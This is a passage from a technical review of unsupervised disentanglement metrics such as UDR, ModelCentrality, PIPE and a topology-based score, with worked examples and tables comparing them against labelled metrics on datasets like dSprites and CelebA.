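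*Robust Disentanglement of a Few Factors at a Time* (Estermann, Marks and Yanik, 2020) showed how strong the bias can be. It used population-based training, in which many candidates train at once, and the worst fifth regularly copy the weights of the best fifth and continue with a slightly altered learning rate, batch size and β. Each candidate was a group of five beta-TCVAEs that differed only in their seeds, so that UDR could score it.

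The resulting models reached a UDR of 0.899, but their MIG was 0.198 and their DCI score 0.210. Models trained from different seeds agreed almost perfectly on horizontal and vertical position, the dSprites factors that change the most pixels, but further training added no other factors. MIG averages over all five dSprites factors, so a model that captures only two of them can score at most 0.4. The missing factors may also explain the low DCI score, because the classifiers that predict them still assign importance to some dimension, which makes dimensions that encode a single factor look mixed.

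Estermann and colleagues then made use of the bias. When models trained from different seeds reliably agree on a few factors, their procedure treats those factors as found and removes most of their variation from the data. It does this by sorting the images by the values of the learned dimensions and keeping a stretch in which those values hardly change. New models trained on this smaller set then have to find other factors. On dSprites, the second round found size, and the third found rotation and shape. When no group of seeds reaches a UDR of 0.1, the procedure treats the remaining variation as noise and stops.

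A final model then trains with the values of the learned dimensions as labels for part of the dataset. On dSprites and 3D Shapes, this model had higher average MIG and DCI scores than the six unsupervised methods in the comparison, and its results varied much less between runs. Its scores were close to those of a model selected with the true labels, although its MIG on 3D Shapes was lower. On dSprites, both models captured only size and the two positions, so good scores on this dataset don't mean that a model has found all five factors.

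### Dependence on the other models

A model's UDR depends on the models it is compared with, which Duan and colleagues call a herd effect. Because UDR is a median of pairwise scores, having one fewer disentangled model can sharply lower the UDR of the others. Suppose that, among ten seeds at one setting, any two disentangled models score 1 and every other pair scores 0.35. If six of the ten are disentangled, each matches five of the other nine, so its median is 1. If only five are disentangled, each matches four, and its median drops to 0.35, the same as for the entangled models.

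This makes UDR poor at finding a lucky run at a poor setting. Duan and colleagues say that UDR can't detect a single disentangled model in a sweep. They recommend comparing models within a setting to choose hyperparameters, and comparing all-to-all to choose a model, because a lucky run may then match good runs at other settings. But the all-to-all score is still a median, so a lucky run scores well only if it matches many other runs.

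UDR doesn't assume a single correct list of factors, but a model scores well only if other seeds learn the same list. If half the seeds learn hue and saturation and the other half learn red, green and blue, all of them can be disentangled and still get low scores. *DAVA* (Estermann and Wattenhofer, 2023) lists this among the weaknesses of scores that compare models. It also notes that UDR strongly favours representations with few informative dimensions, because such representations are more likely to resemble one another, as in the calculation with randomly turned axes.

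### Factors that have no natural order

UDR assumes that factors are continuous, that each fits on a single scale, and that a latent dimension rises or falls steadily with its factor. Position and size meet these conditions, but shape does not. One model might order the three dSprites shapes as square, ellipse, heart along a dimension, and another as ellipse, square, heart. Both dimensions encode only shape, yet the Spearman correlation between them is 0.5, so they contribute 0.5 to the pairwise score instead of 1.

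Angles cause a similar problem. A model that stores a rotation as a sine and a cosine can use any direction as zero degrees. If the zero directions of two models differ by 45 degrees, each dimension of one has a correlation of about 0.7 with both dimensions of the other, so each contributes only 0.35. Neither model mixes rotation with any other factor, so a low score here is not evidence of poor disentanglement. Duan and colleagues expect that a different similarity measure could handle such factors, but left that for later work.

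The score also takes a lot of compute. With 1,800 models per dataset and 50 comparisons each, one dataset requires about 90,000 pairwise comparisons. Five comparisons per model would cut this to 9,000, but each setting would still need several trained models. Duan and colleagues reply that training several seeds is good practice anyway and that the comparisons can run in parallel. This doesn't help much with large networks, where it is hard to find the compute for even a second training run.

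### Tests by other researchers

Estermann and Wattenhofer compared UDR with MIG, DCI and the FactorVAE score on three datasets, using 60 models for each. The models were FactorVAEs and beta-TCVAEs, with six settings per method and five seeds per setting. On MPI3D Toy, a set of simple renderings of a robot arm with seven factors, the correlation between UDR and the label-based metrics reversed direction, so a higher UDR no longer went with better disentanglement. The result calls for some caution because Estermann and Wattenhofer were proposing a rival score, and because five seeds allow only four comparisons per model within a setting, fewer than the smallest number Duan and colleagues tested. Even so, a reversal is a much larger failure than a small loss of accuracy, and it happened with standard methods on a standard dataset.

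UDR also failed in one test on models of sequences. *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization* (2021) studies models that learn a graph of which factors and actions influence which factors at the next step, with a penalty that keeps the number of links small. The paper checks UDR against the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), a labelled metric that pairs learned dimensions with true factors and averages their correlations. On most of its artificial datasets, UDR and MCC rose and fell together. On one dataset, strong penalties led to representations that agreed closely across seeds but had a poor MCC, as in the worked case of shared wrong axes.

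The likely reason is that a very strong penalty pushes every seed to the same poor solution. The researchers still used UDR to choose the penalty, but they first excluded values that left fewer than ten links in the graph on average. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (2024) reports the same exception and uses the same safeguard. Such a rule depends on knowing how the method fails, which a user with a new kind of model may not know. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025) has since used UDR on the internal activations of language models.

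### Use on photographs and faces

On data without labels, Duan and colleagues checked UDR by inspecting traversals. On 3D Cars, the models that UDR ranked high looked disentangled and those it ranked low looked entangled. The researchers also trained 300 beta-VAEs on each of two photograph collections, CelebA (celebrity faces) and ImageNet (objects of many kinds). On both, UDR scores differed clearly between values of β. Three randomly chosen models with a UDR above 0.6 had dimensions that were easier to interpret, and more alike, than those of three models with a UDR below 0.3.

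Even ordinary VAEs could reconstruct only the coarsest features of ImageNet photographs. A high UDR on ImageNet therefore means models trained from different seeds agree on a few coarse features, and they may have missed nearly everything a person would notice in the pictures.

In *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021) provided a check from outside machine learning by testing whether single neurons in a face-processing area of the macaque brain respond to the same properties that a beta-VAE learns. They trained 400 beta-VAEs on 2,100 photographs of faces, with 40 values of β between 0.5 and 20 and ten seeds for each, then used UDR to keep 51 models from the top 15%.

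The neural data came from 159 neurons in two monkeys that had looked at the same faces. For each model, the researchers computed an alignment score, which is high when a single latent dimension is enough to predict a neuron's firing rate. Across all 400 models, UDR and alignment had a Pearson correlation of 0.96. The relationship also held among models with the same β, so UDR did more than separate good settings from bad ones. This is closer to a test of UDR on seeds at a single setting than the published correlations with labelled metrics are, although there were only ten models for each β.

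The 0.96 correlation is probably somewhat inflated. The sweep included very low and very high values of β, and a wide range of quality makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Both scores also start from Lasso weights and reward a single dominant match, so they may share some of their errors. But alignment did depend on the real neurons, since it fell sharply when the researchers replaced the neurons' responses with random mixtures of them. The axes that the seeds agreed on therefore corresponded to something outside the networks, which is evidence that they weren't arbitrary.

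Higgins and colleagues also asked 300 people to name what 11 of the latent dimensions did, choosing from 17 options that included "none of the above". On average, 32.1% of the participants chose the same label for a dimension, compared with 11.8% expected by chance, and agreement on individual dimensions ranged from 10.9% to 70.5%. All the dimensions came from models the researchers already considered well disentangled, so the study supports the claim that such models are partly interpretable but doesn't test whether models with a low UDR are less so. The models had also found only some of the dimensions along which faces vary, which the researchers attribute to the small number of photographs. A more suitable face dataset yielded at least twice as many dimensions.

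Soulos and Isik (2024), in *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network*, used UDR in a similar way in a study of human brain scans. They trained 480 models on CelebA, half of them beta-VAEs and half FactorVAEs, with 24, 32, 48 or 64 latent dimensions. The model with the highest UDR was a FactorVAE with 24 dimensions, the smallest number they tried. They suggest that the training penalty works less well with more dimensions. UDR also gives higher scores to representations with few informative dimensions, which could explain the same result, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

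The two researchers then labelled the chosen model's dimensions from traversals of 15 faces. They settled on labels for 16 of the 24, including smile, skin tone and head rotation, though two of these labels came from only one researcher. They judged the other eight entangled. In an ordinary VAE of the same size, which they also picked by its UDR, each traversal changed several things. The brain scans provide little evidence about UDR, because the chosen model predicted responses in face-selective areas about as well as the ordinary VAE did.

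Models trained on real photographs could agree across seeds without being disentangled. The dimension labelled as smile sometimes also added sunglasses, and Soulos and Isik suspect that people wearing sunglasses in CelebA tend to be smiling. The models all learn from the same photographs, so they may all merge smiling and sunglasses in the same way, and this agreement would raise their UDR scores.

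## Other ways of comparing models

UDR matches the latent dimensions of trained models one by one. Two later scores are also based on the premise that good models resemble one another, but they measure the resemblance differently. ModelCentrality tests whether one model's encoder can identify another model's latent dimensions, and a 2022 method compares networks' training trajectories.

### Borrowing labels from another model

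In *InfoGAN-CR and ModelCentrality*, Lin, Thekumparampil and colleagues (2020) wanted a selection rule that works for generative adversarial networks, or GANs. A GAN trains a generator, which turns random numbers into images, to fool a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. InfoGAN, an earlier variant, reserves a few of the generator's input numbers as latent codes and trains an encoder to recover them from the image, so the codes play the role of a VAE's latent dimensions. InfoGAN-CR, their variant, also generates pairs of images that share the value of one code and trains another network to identify the shared code. The generator learns to make that task easy, which pushes each code towards a distinct visible effect.

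The FactorVAE score needs groups of images in which one factor stays fixed. ModelCentrality gets such groups from another trained model:

1. Take a model i to test and a model j to supply the images.
2. Generate groups of images with model j. Within each group, keep one of j's codes fixed and draw the others at random.
3. Run the images through the encoder of model i and compute the FactorVAE score, treating j's codes as the true factors. Call the result A(i, j).
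4. Swap the two models and average: B(i, j) = [A(i, j) + A(j, i)] / 2.
5. Average over all the other models in a pool of N:

s(i) = 1/(N − 1) · Σ B(i, j), summed over j ≠ i

The rule selects the model with the highest s. This model is the medoid of the pool, the member closest on average to all the others.

Suppose a pool has two well-disentangled models, 1 and 2, and an entangled model 3, with these values of A:

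| Encoder tested | Images from 1 | Images from 2 | Images from 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | – | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Model 2 | 0.89 | – | 0.45 |
| Model 3 | 0.60 | 0.55 | – |

The averages are B(1, 2) = 0.92, B(1, 3) = 0.55 and B(2, 3) = 0.50. The final scores are 0.735 for model 1, 0.71 for model 2 and 0.525 for model 3, so the rule selects model 1. B(1, 2) contributes equally to the scores of models 1 and 2, so model 1 scores higher than model 2 only because it is slightly more similar to model 3, the entangled model. This effect is small in a pool with many good models.

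ModelCentrality inherits the faults of the FactorVAE score, including the perfect value it gives to the thoroughly mixed representation that Sepliarskaia and colleagues constructed. Its chance level is also above zero, since guessing the fixed code at random gives 0.2 when there are five codes.

### ModelCentrality against tuning with labels

Lin and colleagues trained 76 InfoGAN-CR models and 40 FactorVAEs on dSprites and compared several ways of choosing among them. In this table, the rows for tuning with labels give averages over runs at one setting, and the other rows give the scores of the models each rule selected.

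| Models and selection | FactorVAE score | DCI | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoGAN-CR, tuned with labels | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| InfoGAN-CR, ModelCentrality | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| InfoGAN-CR, UDR (Lasso) | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| FactorVAE, penalty weight 20 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| FactorVAE, ModelCentrality | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| FactorVAE, UDR (Lasso) | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

ModelCentrality clearly led among the GANs. Among the FactorVAEs its advantage was small, and its choice had a lower MIG than UDR's.

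On 3DTeapots, a dataset of rendered teapots with three colour factors and two rotations, the gap was larger. The InfoGAN-CR model that ModelCentrality selected had a FactorVAE score of 1.00 and a MIG of 0.53. The best averages the researchers obtained with labels, across three methods, were 0.82 and 0.38.

ModelCentrality can seem to beat tuning with labels here because it picks a single run, whereas tuning with labels picks a setting and reports the average over its runs. Lin and colleagues point out this difference, and they also found that InfoGAN-CR occasionally produces a very badly disentangled model, which lowers the average. On 3DTeapots, their best InfoGAN-CR run also had a FactorVAE score of 1.0, so choosing a single run with labels could have done equally well. The results show that ModelCentrality can find one of the best runs in a pool, which is a strong result for a method without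 labels.

The pools were also favourable because they drew on settings already tuned with labels, which a user with a new dataset would not have. The 76 dSprites models covered nine settings, with eight runs each and four extra runs at the setting used for the label-tuned models. Twelve of the 76 therefore came from a setting already known to be good. On 3DTeapots, the grid of settings was centred on the label-tuned one.

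### UDR on GANs

Duan and colleagues had validated UDR only on VAEs. On the 76 GANs, both the Lasso and the Spearman versions of UDR were nearly uncorrelated with the labelled metrics, while ModelCentrality correlated closely with all seven. On the 40 FactorVAEs, UDR correlated weakly with the labelled metrics and ModelCentrality correlated strongly. On 90 InfoGAN-CR models trained on 3DTeapots, ModelCentrality still correlated positively with the labelled metrics, but the relationship was noisier, and those metrics also agreed less with one another.

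When Lin and colleagues sorted the table of B values by the true FactorVAE score, the best GANs were close together and the worst were far from everything. The premise behind UDR therefore held for this pool, and UDR probably failed because of how it measures similarity. Lin and colleagues blame the Lasso version's sensitivity to its penalty setting, its restriction to linear relationships, and its inability to handle discrete codes. This doesn't explain why the Spearman version, which doesn't assume linear relationships, failed too.

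The weak result on FactorVAEs is less damaging for UDR because the four settings in that pool had average FactorVAE scores between 0.79 and 0.83, and correlations tend to be low when models differ so little. Duan and colleagues used a much wider range of methods and settings. Lin and colleagues were also testing UDR as a rival to their own method, though they used the variant that Duan and colleagues recommend for choosing a single model, which compares each model with all the others in the pool.

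### Comparing training histories

*Evaluating Disentanglement in Generative Models Without Knowledge of Latent Factors* (Holtz, Mishne and Cloninger, 2022) compares how VAEs change during training. Rolínek and colleagues argue that a VAE's decoder tends towards orthogonal columns. From this, Holtz and colleagues hypothesise that, at settings which favour disentanglement, the decoder will develop in much the same way whatever the seed.

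For each setting, they train several seeds and pass one fixed set of images through every network. After each epoch, or pass through the training data, they record the activations of the decoder's hidden units. They then summarise each network's history in a table of similarities called a multislice kernel, which has one row and one column for every combination of image and epoch:

- Two images at the same epoch have a similarity of exp(−d^α/σ²), where d is the distance between the activations they cause.
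- One image at two different epochs has a similarity of exp(−d²/ε²), which is high if the decoder's response to it has changed little.
- All other entries are zero.

Here α, σ and ε control how quickly similarity falls with distance. With 100 images and 20 epochs, the table has 2,000 rows, and each row has at most 119 non-zero entries, 100 for the images at the same epoch and 19 for the same image at other epochs.

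Next, the method divides each row by its sum to turn its entries into the probabilities of a random walk between image-epoch pairs. Taking several steps of this walk links pairs that have no direct similarity. The method then stacks the tables for all the seeds and uses a singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a table, to place every network's image-epoch pairs in one shared space, called the joint embedding. Because the rows stand for images rather than hidden units, the method can also compare networks with different architectures.

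Each seed now corresponds to a cloud of points. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how far apart two clouds are:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)] + E[k(y, y′)]

Here x and x′ are points from one cloud, y and y′ are points from the other, and k is a similarity that equals 1 for identical points. If each cloud is a single point, the formula reduces to 2 − 2k(x, y), which is 0 when the points coincide and approaches 2 as they move apart. A setting's score is the average MMD over all pairs of seeds, and a low score means that the seeds trained alike.

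Holtz and colleagues tested the score on dSprites with five values of β and five numbers of latent dimensions. These are the rank correlations with three labelled metrics:

| Seeds per setting | beta-VAE score | FactorVAE score | MIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.54 ± 0.12 | 0.56 ± 0.21 | 0.60 ± 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.57 ± 0.06 | 0.60 ± 0.09 | 0.65 ± 0.03 |
| 25 | 0.61 ± 0.02 | 0.60 ± 0.04 | 0.69 ± 0.02 |

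The values look similar to those for UDR, but the task was easier. The method gives each setting a single score, and Holtz and colleagues compared it with the labelled score averaged over that setting's seeds, which largely cancelled out the differences between seeds. The UDR correlations included those differences. The method can help choose β or the number of latent dimensions, but it can't choose among the seeds at one setting.

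The settings that scored best also raise doubts. Networks with four latent dimensions had the best scores, which Holtz and colleagues take as a success because they count four factors in dSprites, treating horizontal and vertical position as one. But a network with four dimensions can't give each of the usual five factors its own dimension, so the measure may be too lenient towards incomplete models, as UDR is. For a fixed number of dimensions, the MMD generally rose with β, so low values of β scored better. This is hard to reconcile with the case for raising β.

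The rotation argument from the second section shows another weakness of the score. If someone rotates a trained model's latent dimensions and adjusts the decoder's first layer to undo the rotation, every later activation stays the same, and so does the kernel. If the score tracks disentanglement, it must do so indirectly, because the conditions that make training stable also tend to produce good axes.

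Holtz and colleagues also tested how label errors affect the labelled metrics. They added noise to the dSprites factor values and correlated each metric's scores with those from clean labels. At the mildest noise level, the Pearson correlation was 0.86 for MIG, 0.84 for the FactorVAE score and 0.69 for the beta-VAE score. At the harshest, the values were 0.67, 0.63 and 0.47. The label-free score has a correlation of 1.0 throughout because it never uses the labels, so this doesn't measure its accuracy. A more useful comparison is how well the label-free score and the noisy metrics each match the clean metrics. With 25 seeds, the label-free score has a rank correlation of 0.69 with clean MIG, so it matches clean MIG about as well as MIG with the noisiest labels does, at 0.67. For the beta-VAE score, the label-free score does better, at 0.61 against 0.47. These comparisons are rough because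 they set rank correlations against Pearson correlations.

The paper also reports correlations with performance on two later tasks, but all its comparisons with labelled metrics use dSprites, and it doesn't compare its score with UDR.

### Using agreement during training

As the previous section described, Estermann and colleagues use agreement to train models as well as to choose among them. Their later rounds label only the slice of images where the first learned factors hardly change, so they repeat the procedure from other slices, using up to three slices in all. Most of the gain in MIG and DCI came from the first slice. Later slices improved the averages further and tended to reduce the variation between runs. The value of β to which the population converged fell sharply after the first slice began, which fits the usual account of beta-VAEs, since the remaining factors change few pixels.

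Part of the advantage over ordinary VAEs probably comes from tuning. The comparison models covered a range of fixed settings, including poor ones, while the population adjusted its settings as it trained. The final stage also selects for high MIG, measured against labels from earlier rounds, so an entangled dimension that passed the UDR test would become a target for the final model.

The method needs a lot of compute, since each round trains 56 candidates of five VAEs each, or 280 networks. If each of the three slices needs two rounds, the total is seven rounds and 1,960 networks before the final model. On CelebA, the resulting dimensions included skin colour, head rotation and baldness, but traversals are the only evidence for them.

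### Mostly bad pools

The premise that good models resemble one another says little about how many good models a pool needs. Simple arithmetic with ten models shows how much this matters. Suppose the similarity B is 0.9 between two good models and 0.4 between a good and a bad one. The ModelCentrality scores then depend on how similar the bad models are to each other:

| Pool | Similarity between bad models | Score of a good model | Score of a bad model |
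|---|---|---|---|
| 6 good, 4 bad | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| 2 good, 8 bad | 0.4 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| 2 good, 8 bad | 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 3 good, 7 bad | 0.9 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
| 1 good, 9 bad | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

In the second row, ModelCentrality can still find the good models, because one close match raises a model's average. UDR's median would miss them, since eight of a good model's nine comparisons are with bad models. But the good models lead by only 0.06, and in the third row a slight resemblance among the bad models reverses the order. In the fourth row, the bad models share the same wrong axes and easily outscore the good ones. In the last row, the only good model has no other good model to match.

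On some datasets, every model may disentangle poorly. Lin and colleagues made a dataset of 1,080 images of a white disc whose position is set by its distance from the centre and its angle. FactorVAE, InfoGAN and InfoGAN-CR all mixed the two. ModelCentrality would still rank one model first in a pool of such models, so a user should look at the scores as well as their order. With two codes, chance is 0.5, and if the most central model scores near that, the pool probably contains no group of models that agree.

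High agreement isn't proof either, because it can depend on a detail of the images. The usual 3DTeapots images show only some orientations. When Lin and colleagues included every orientation, InfoGAN-CR learned roughly the same three angles in repeated runs. They suspected that the fixed overhead light was revealing the vertical axis. When they randomized the light's position for each image, the model no longer learned a disentangled representation.

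### Biases that every model shares

The bad models in the fourth row of the table agree because they are all biased in the same direction. Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021) showed in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures* that a small change to the images can push a whole family of methods towards entangled axes.

They trained several beta-VAEs on a dataset and kept the one with the highest MIG and the one with the lowest. They then trained another network to add a faint pattern to each image. The pattern made the images easier to reconstruct from the entangled model's latent dimensions and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled model's. The factors behind each image stayed the same. New models trained on the altered 3D Shapes images had these average MIG scores over ten seeds:

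| Method | Original | Altered | Random noise of the same size |
|---|---|---|---|
| beta-VAE | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| beta-TCVAE | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.60 |
| SlowVAE | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

All four VAE methods failed on the altered images, even SlowVAE, which also uses the order of images in a sequence. Permutation Contrastive Learning (PCL), which uses sequences too but isn't a VAE, was unaffected. An ordinary autoencoder, which has no preference for particular axes, had a MIG of 0.06 on the original images, so the alteration removed almost all of the beta-VAE's advantage over it. On dSprites, the alteration reduced the beta-VAE's MIG from 0.23 to 0.07, but random noise also reduced it, to 0.14, so the evidence is weaker there.

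Zietlow and colleagues didn't measure how well models trained on the altered images agree across seeds. UDR would correctly be low if the models learned different entangled axes, but wrongly high if they learned the same ones. The second outcome is plausible because the pattern favours the axes of one particular entangled model. Computing UDR or ModelCentrality on these models would directly test the premise the two metrics share.

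Agreement between a VAE and a method such as PCL would be better evidence than agreement between two VAEs, because the two are less likely to share a bias. But comparing them would require a similarity measure that works for both, and ModelCentrality needs a generator, which encoder-only methods lack.

### When the best model is unusual

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2021) tested UDR and ModelCentrality on outlier detectors, which rank the items in a dataset by how abnormal they seem, in *A Large-scale Study on Unsupervised Outlier Model Selection*. They ran 297 models, made from eight detection methods at various settings, on 39 real datasets and used each score to pick one model per dataset. They used the true outliers only to check the choice. To adapt the scores, they compared the models' rankings of items, and for UDR they compared versions of the same detector with different settings instead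 of different seeds.

They measured quality by average precision, which is high when the true outliers are near the top of a model's ranking:

| Choice of model | Average precision | Comparable to |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.342 | 144th best of 297 |
| UDR | 0.379 to 0.384 | 93rd to 109th |
| ModelCentrality | 0.395 to 0.404 | 81st to 89th |
| Isolation forest, random settings | 0.399 | 84th |

The ranges cover three ways of comparing rankings. Both scores beat random choice, but neither was significantly better than an isolation forest (a standard detector) with random settings. It makes little sense to train 297 models to match one detector that needs little compute.

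This result applies only partly to disentanglement. Ma and colleagues doubt UDR's premise for outlier detectors, since a good detector can behave very differently at different settings. But the averaging problem applies in both fields, because a score that increases with similarity to the rest of the pool puts an unusually good model at a disadvantage. On 28 of the 39 datasets, another family of detectors did better than isolation forests, so the pool often contained better models that the agreement scores did not select.

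## Scores computed from a single model

UDR, ModelCentrality and the comparison of training histories all need a pool of models, and they tend to miss a good model that has few good neighbours. A single-model score avoids this problem, but it must measure something that changes when latent dimensions mix factors. The simplest candidate is the correlation between a model's latent dimensions. *On the relationship between disentanglement and multi-task learning* (2021) calls such scores questionable, because linear correlations can miss more complicated dependence and often work badly with many dimensions.

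Newer scores are based on the outputs a model generates or on which parts of the input each latent dimension affects. Most of the evidence for these scores comes from the researchers who proposed them. Carbonneau and colleagues deliberately left label-free metrics out of their review.

### The shape of a model's outputs

Suppose a model generates points on the surface of a tube, with one latent dimension for height and another for the angle around the tube. Fixing the height and varying the angle produces a circle, which has a hole in the middle. Fixing the angle and varying the height produces a straight line, which has no hole. If one dimension instead controls only the height up to a certain level, and both the height and the angle above it, the shape produced by fixing that dimension will depend on the value at which it is fixed.

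Zhou, Zelikman and colleagues built a score on this idea in *Evaluating the Disentanglement of Deep Generative Models with Manifold Topology* (2020). Topology studies features of a shape, such as holes, that survive stretching and bending. To find holes in a cloud of points, they use persistent homology, which places a ball around every point, grows all the balls at the same rate, and joins points whose balls touch. Points scattered around a circle first form separate clumps, then a ring with a hole, and finally a filled disc. The method records when each hole appears and disappears. A long-lasting hole probably belongs to the real shape, while a brief one is more likely an accident of sampling.

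The procedure has five steps:

1. Draw a batch of latent vectors and set one latent dimension to the same value in all of them, leaving the others random.
2. Generate the images and convert each to 64 numbers with VGG16, an image network trained on photographs.
3. Run persistent homology on the resulting points, and record the share of the process during which there were no holes, one hole, two holes and so on.
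4. Repeat this for other values of the fixed dimension, and average the records.
5. Compare the averages for every pair of latent dimensions, and group the dimensions with similar shapes.

Both the averaging and the comparison use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution has to move, and how far, to turn it into the other. Moving weight from "one hole" to "two holes" therefore adds less distance than moving it to "ten holes". On real dSprites images, the average distance between unlike shapes was 2.93 times that between like shapes. The ratio was 1.60 for an earlier method that used ordinary Euclidean distances and averages.

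The grouping produces a table M′ with one row and one column for each group of dimensions, whose entries measure similarity. The score adds up the similarities within groups and subtracts those between different groups:

μ = Σ M′(a, a) − Σ M′(a, b), with the second sum over all a ≠ b

If M′ has rows (0.9, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), then μ = 1.7 − 0.4 = 1.3. Because μ has no fixed maximum, its value is useful mainly for comparing models on the same dataset.

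The score assumes that different factors produce different shapes, because the procedure treats dimensions with the same shape as a single group. It counts only ring-shaped holes, since higher-dimensional ones take too much computation. It also depends on VGG16, although Zhou and colleagues present the score as needing only the generative model.

Another weakness is that step 4 averages over the values of the fixed dimension. The tube argument is about whether the shape changes along a dimension, but the final comparison uses only each dimension's average shape. A dimension whose shape changes halfway along therefore loses points only if the change makes its average resemble that of another group.

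### Rankings by the topological score

Zhou and colleagues computed μ for five runs of each model, mostly with default settings. They also computed a version that uses labels, which compares the shapes of the generated images with those of real images that share a factor value. These are the averages and standard deviations:

| Model | dSprites, no labels | dSprites, with labels | CelebA, no labels |
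|---|---|---|---|
| AnnealedVAE | 23.53 ± 8.14 | 3.55 ± 4.25 | 4.73 ± 2.27 |
| beta-TCVAE | 14.92 ± 3.46 | −0.79 ± 1.35 | 10.66 ± 2.48 |
| InfoGAN-CR | 9.73 ± 4.03 | 1.85 ± 2.63 | 0.72 ± 0.27 |
| FactorVAE | 8.66 ± 1.83 | 0.35 ± 0.90 | 8.53 ± 4.53 |
| InfoGAN | 7.42 ± 1.19 | 0.16 ± 0.92 | 1.11 ± 0.81 |
| VAE | 7.05 ± 1.25 | 1.54 ± 1.27 | 6.98 ± 2.78 |
| beta-VAE | 6.53 ± 2.89 | 1.81 ± 2.90 | 15.10 ± 8.94 |

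They report that μ ranks the models on dSprites much as MIG does, except for the beta-VAE, but they give no correlation coefficient. They also took the MIG values from earlier papers, so the two scores come from different training runs. Since MIG varies between seeds, the similar ranking is weak evidence that the scores agree.

On dSprites, the scores in the table give a rank correlation of only 0.14 between the label-free and labelled versions of μ. The beta-TCVAE ranks second without labels and last with them. With seven models and such large standard deviations, the true agreement could be much higher or lower. Zhou and colleagues expect some disagreement because the labelled version accepts only one list of factors, but they also say the usual list is reasonable for dSprites.

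The beta-VAE ranks last on dSprites and first on CelebA. Zhou and colleagues conclude that performance depends on the dataset. Noise is another possible explanation, since the standard deviation of the beta-VAE's score on CelebA is more than half its average.

On high-resolution CelebA images, StyleGAN scored higher on μ (1.03) than ProGAN (0.68). Both are GANs that generate realistic faces. Perceptual path length, a metric published with StyleGAN in 2019, ranks them the same way. It takes small steps through the latent space and uses a network meant to approximate human perception to measure how much the image changes at each step. A short path shows only that images change smoothly, though people sometimes read it as a sign of disentanglement. Zhou and colleagues also object that the method is specific to faces, because it crops out the background first. The agreement between μ and perceptual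 path length is weak evidence, since two scores that rank two models at random will agree half the time.

### Shuffling the latent dimensions

If a model stores size in one latent dimension and position in another, any size should go with any position. Giving one sprite's size number to another sprite should still produce a plausible image. PIPE, short for posterior indifference projection equivalence, tests this. Estermann and Wattenhofer introduced it together with DAVA, a way of training VAEs on the same principle. They measure it as follows:

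1. Encode real images and decode them again, which gives a set of reconstructed images.
2. Encode a batch of real images, shuffle the values of each latent dimension separately across the batch, and decode the results. This gives a set of generated images.
3. Train a network called a discriminator for 10,000 steps to tell the two sets apart.
4. Measure its accuracy on images it has not seen, and report 2 · (1 − accuracy).

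A discriminator that can only guess has an accuracy of 0.5, which gives a score of 1. An accuracy of 0.9 gives 0.2, and a perfect discriminator gives 0.

Estermann and Wattenhofer argue that a disentangled model must pass this test. If shuffling changes the set of images, either the latent dimensions depend on one another, although the true factors are independent, or the decoder produces images that no combination of factors would produce.

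This argument assumes that the true factors are independent. In the earlier example of fruit pictures, colour depends on the type of fruit. A model with one dimension for type and another for colour would produce purple bananas after shuffling, and the discriminator would easily spot them. PIPE would then give a low score to a model that had separated the two factors correctly.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a model is disentangled. Suppose a dataset has four equally common images, in which a sprite is small or large and on the left or the right. An encoder could represent them like this:

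| Size | Position | First latent dimension | Second latent dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| small | left | 0 | 1 |
| small | right | 0 | 0 |
| large | left | 1 | 0 |
| large | right | 1 | 1 |

The first dimension records the size. The second is 1 for small sprites on the left and large sprites on the right, and 0 otherwise. Each pair of latent values occurs for a quarter of the images, so the two dimensions are independent. Shuffling them gives the same four images in the same proportions, so PIPE gives a perfect score. But changing only the first dimension from 0 to 1 can turn a small sprite on the left into a large sprite on the right, which changes both factors. The construction behind the impossibility theorem mixes continuous factors in the same way.

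A model whose decoder produces the same image for every latent vector also passes, because shuffling has no effect. This happened with FactorVAEs on MPI3D Toy, which had an average PIPE score of 0.99 but a MIG of 0.02, and Estermann and Wattenhofer excluded the PIPE score from their comparison.

Subtracting the reconstruction error from the PIPE score improved its agreement with labelled metrics on 3D Shapes and MPI3D Toy but worsened it on AbstractDSprites, a version of dSprites with coloured shapes and backgrounds. The PIPE paper therefore leaves the error out and advises users to first discard models that reconstruct the data badly, then choose among the rest by PIPE.

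The version they compute also differs from the one in their argument. Instead of shuffling, they draw each latent dimension uniformly from its observed range, which they found works slightly better. But a disentangled model may have a normally distributed dimension, and uniform draws then give too many extreme values. For a standard normal dimension with a range of −3 to 3, an ideal discriminator would limit the score to about 0.63. A disentangled model can therefore fail this version of the test even when its factors are independent.

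### PIPE's agreement with labelled metrics

Estermann and Wattenhofer compared PIPE and UDR with the labelled metrics on 3D Shapes, AbstractDSprites and MPI3D Toy. PIPE correlated positively with the labelled metrics and generally did better than UDR and ModelCentrality. Its correlations with those two scores were low or negative, so it measures a different aspect of the models. Because PIPE doesn't depend on a pool, it can in principle identify a single disentangled model among many entangled ones. As with UDR, its correlations with the labelled metrics don't show how well it ranks seeds at one setting.

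The paper's results on SmallNORB, a dataset of photographed toys that was not part of the correlation study, are less encouraging. These are the averages for four training methods, including ControlVAE, which like AnnealedVAE controls how much information the latent dimensions carry:

| Method | PIPE | MIG | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactorVAE | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.0101 |
| beta-TCVAE | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.0032 |
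| AnnealedVAE | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.0020 |
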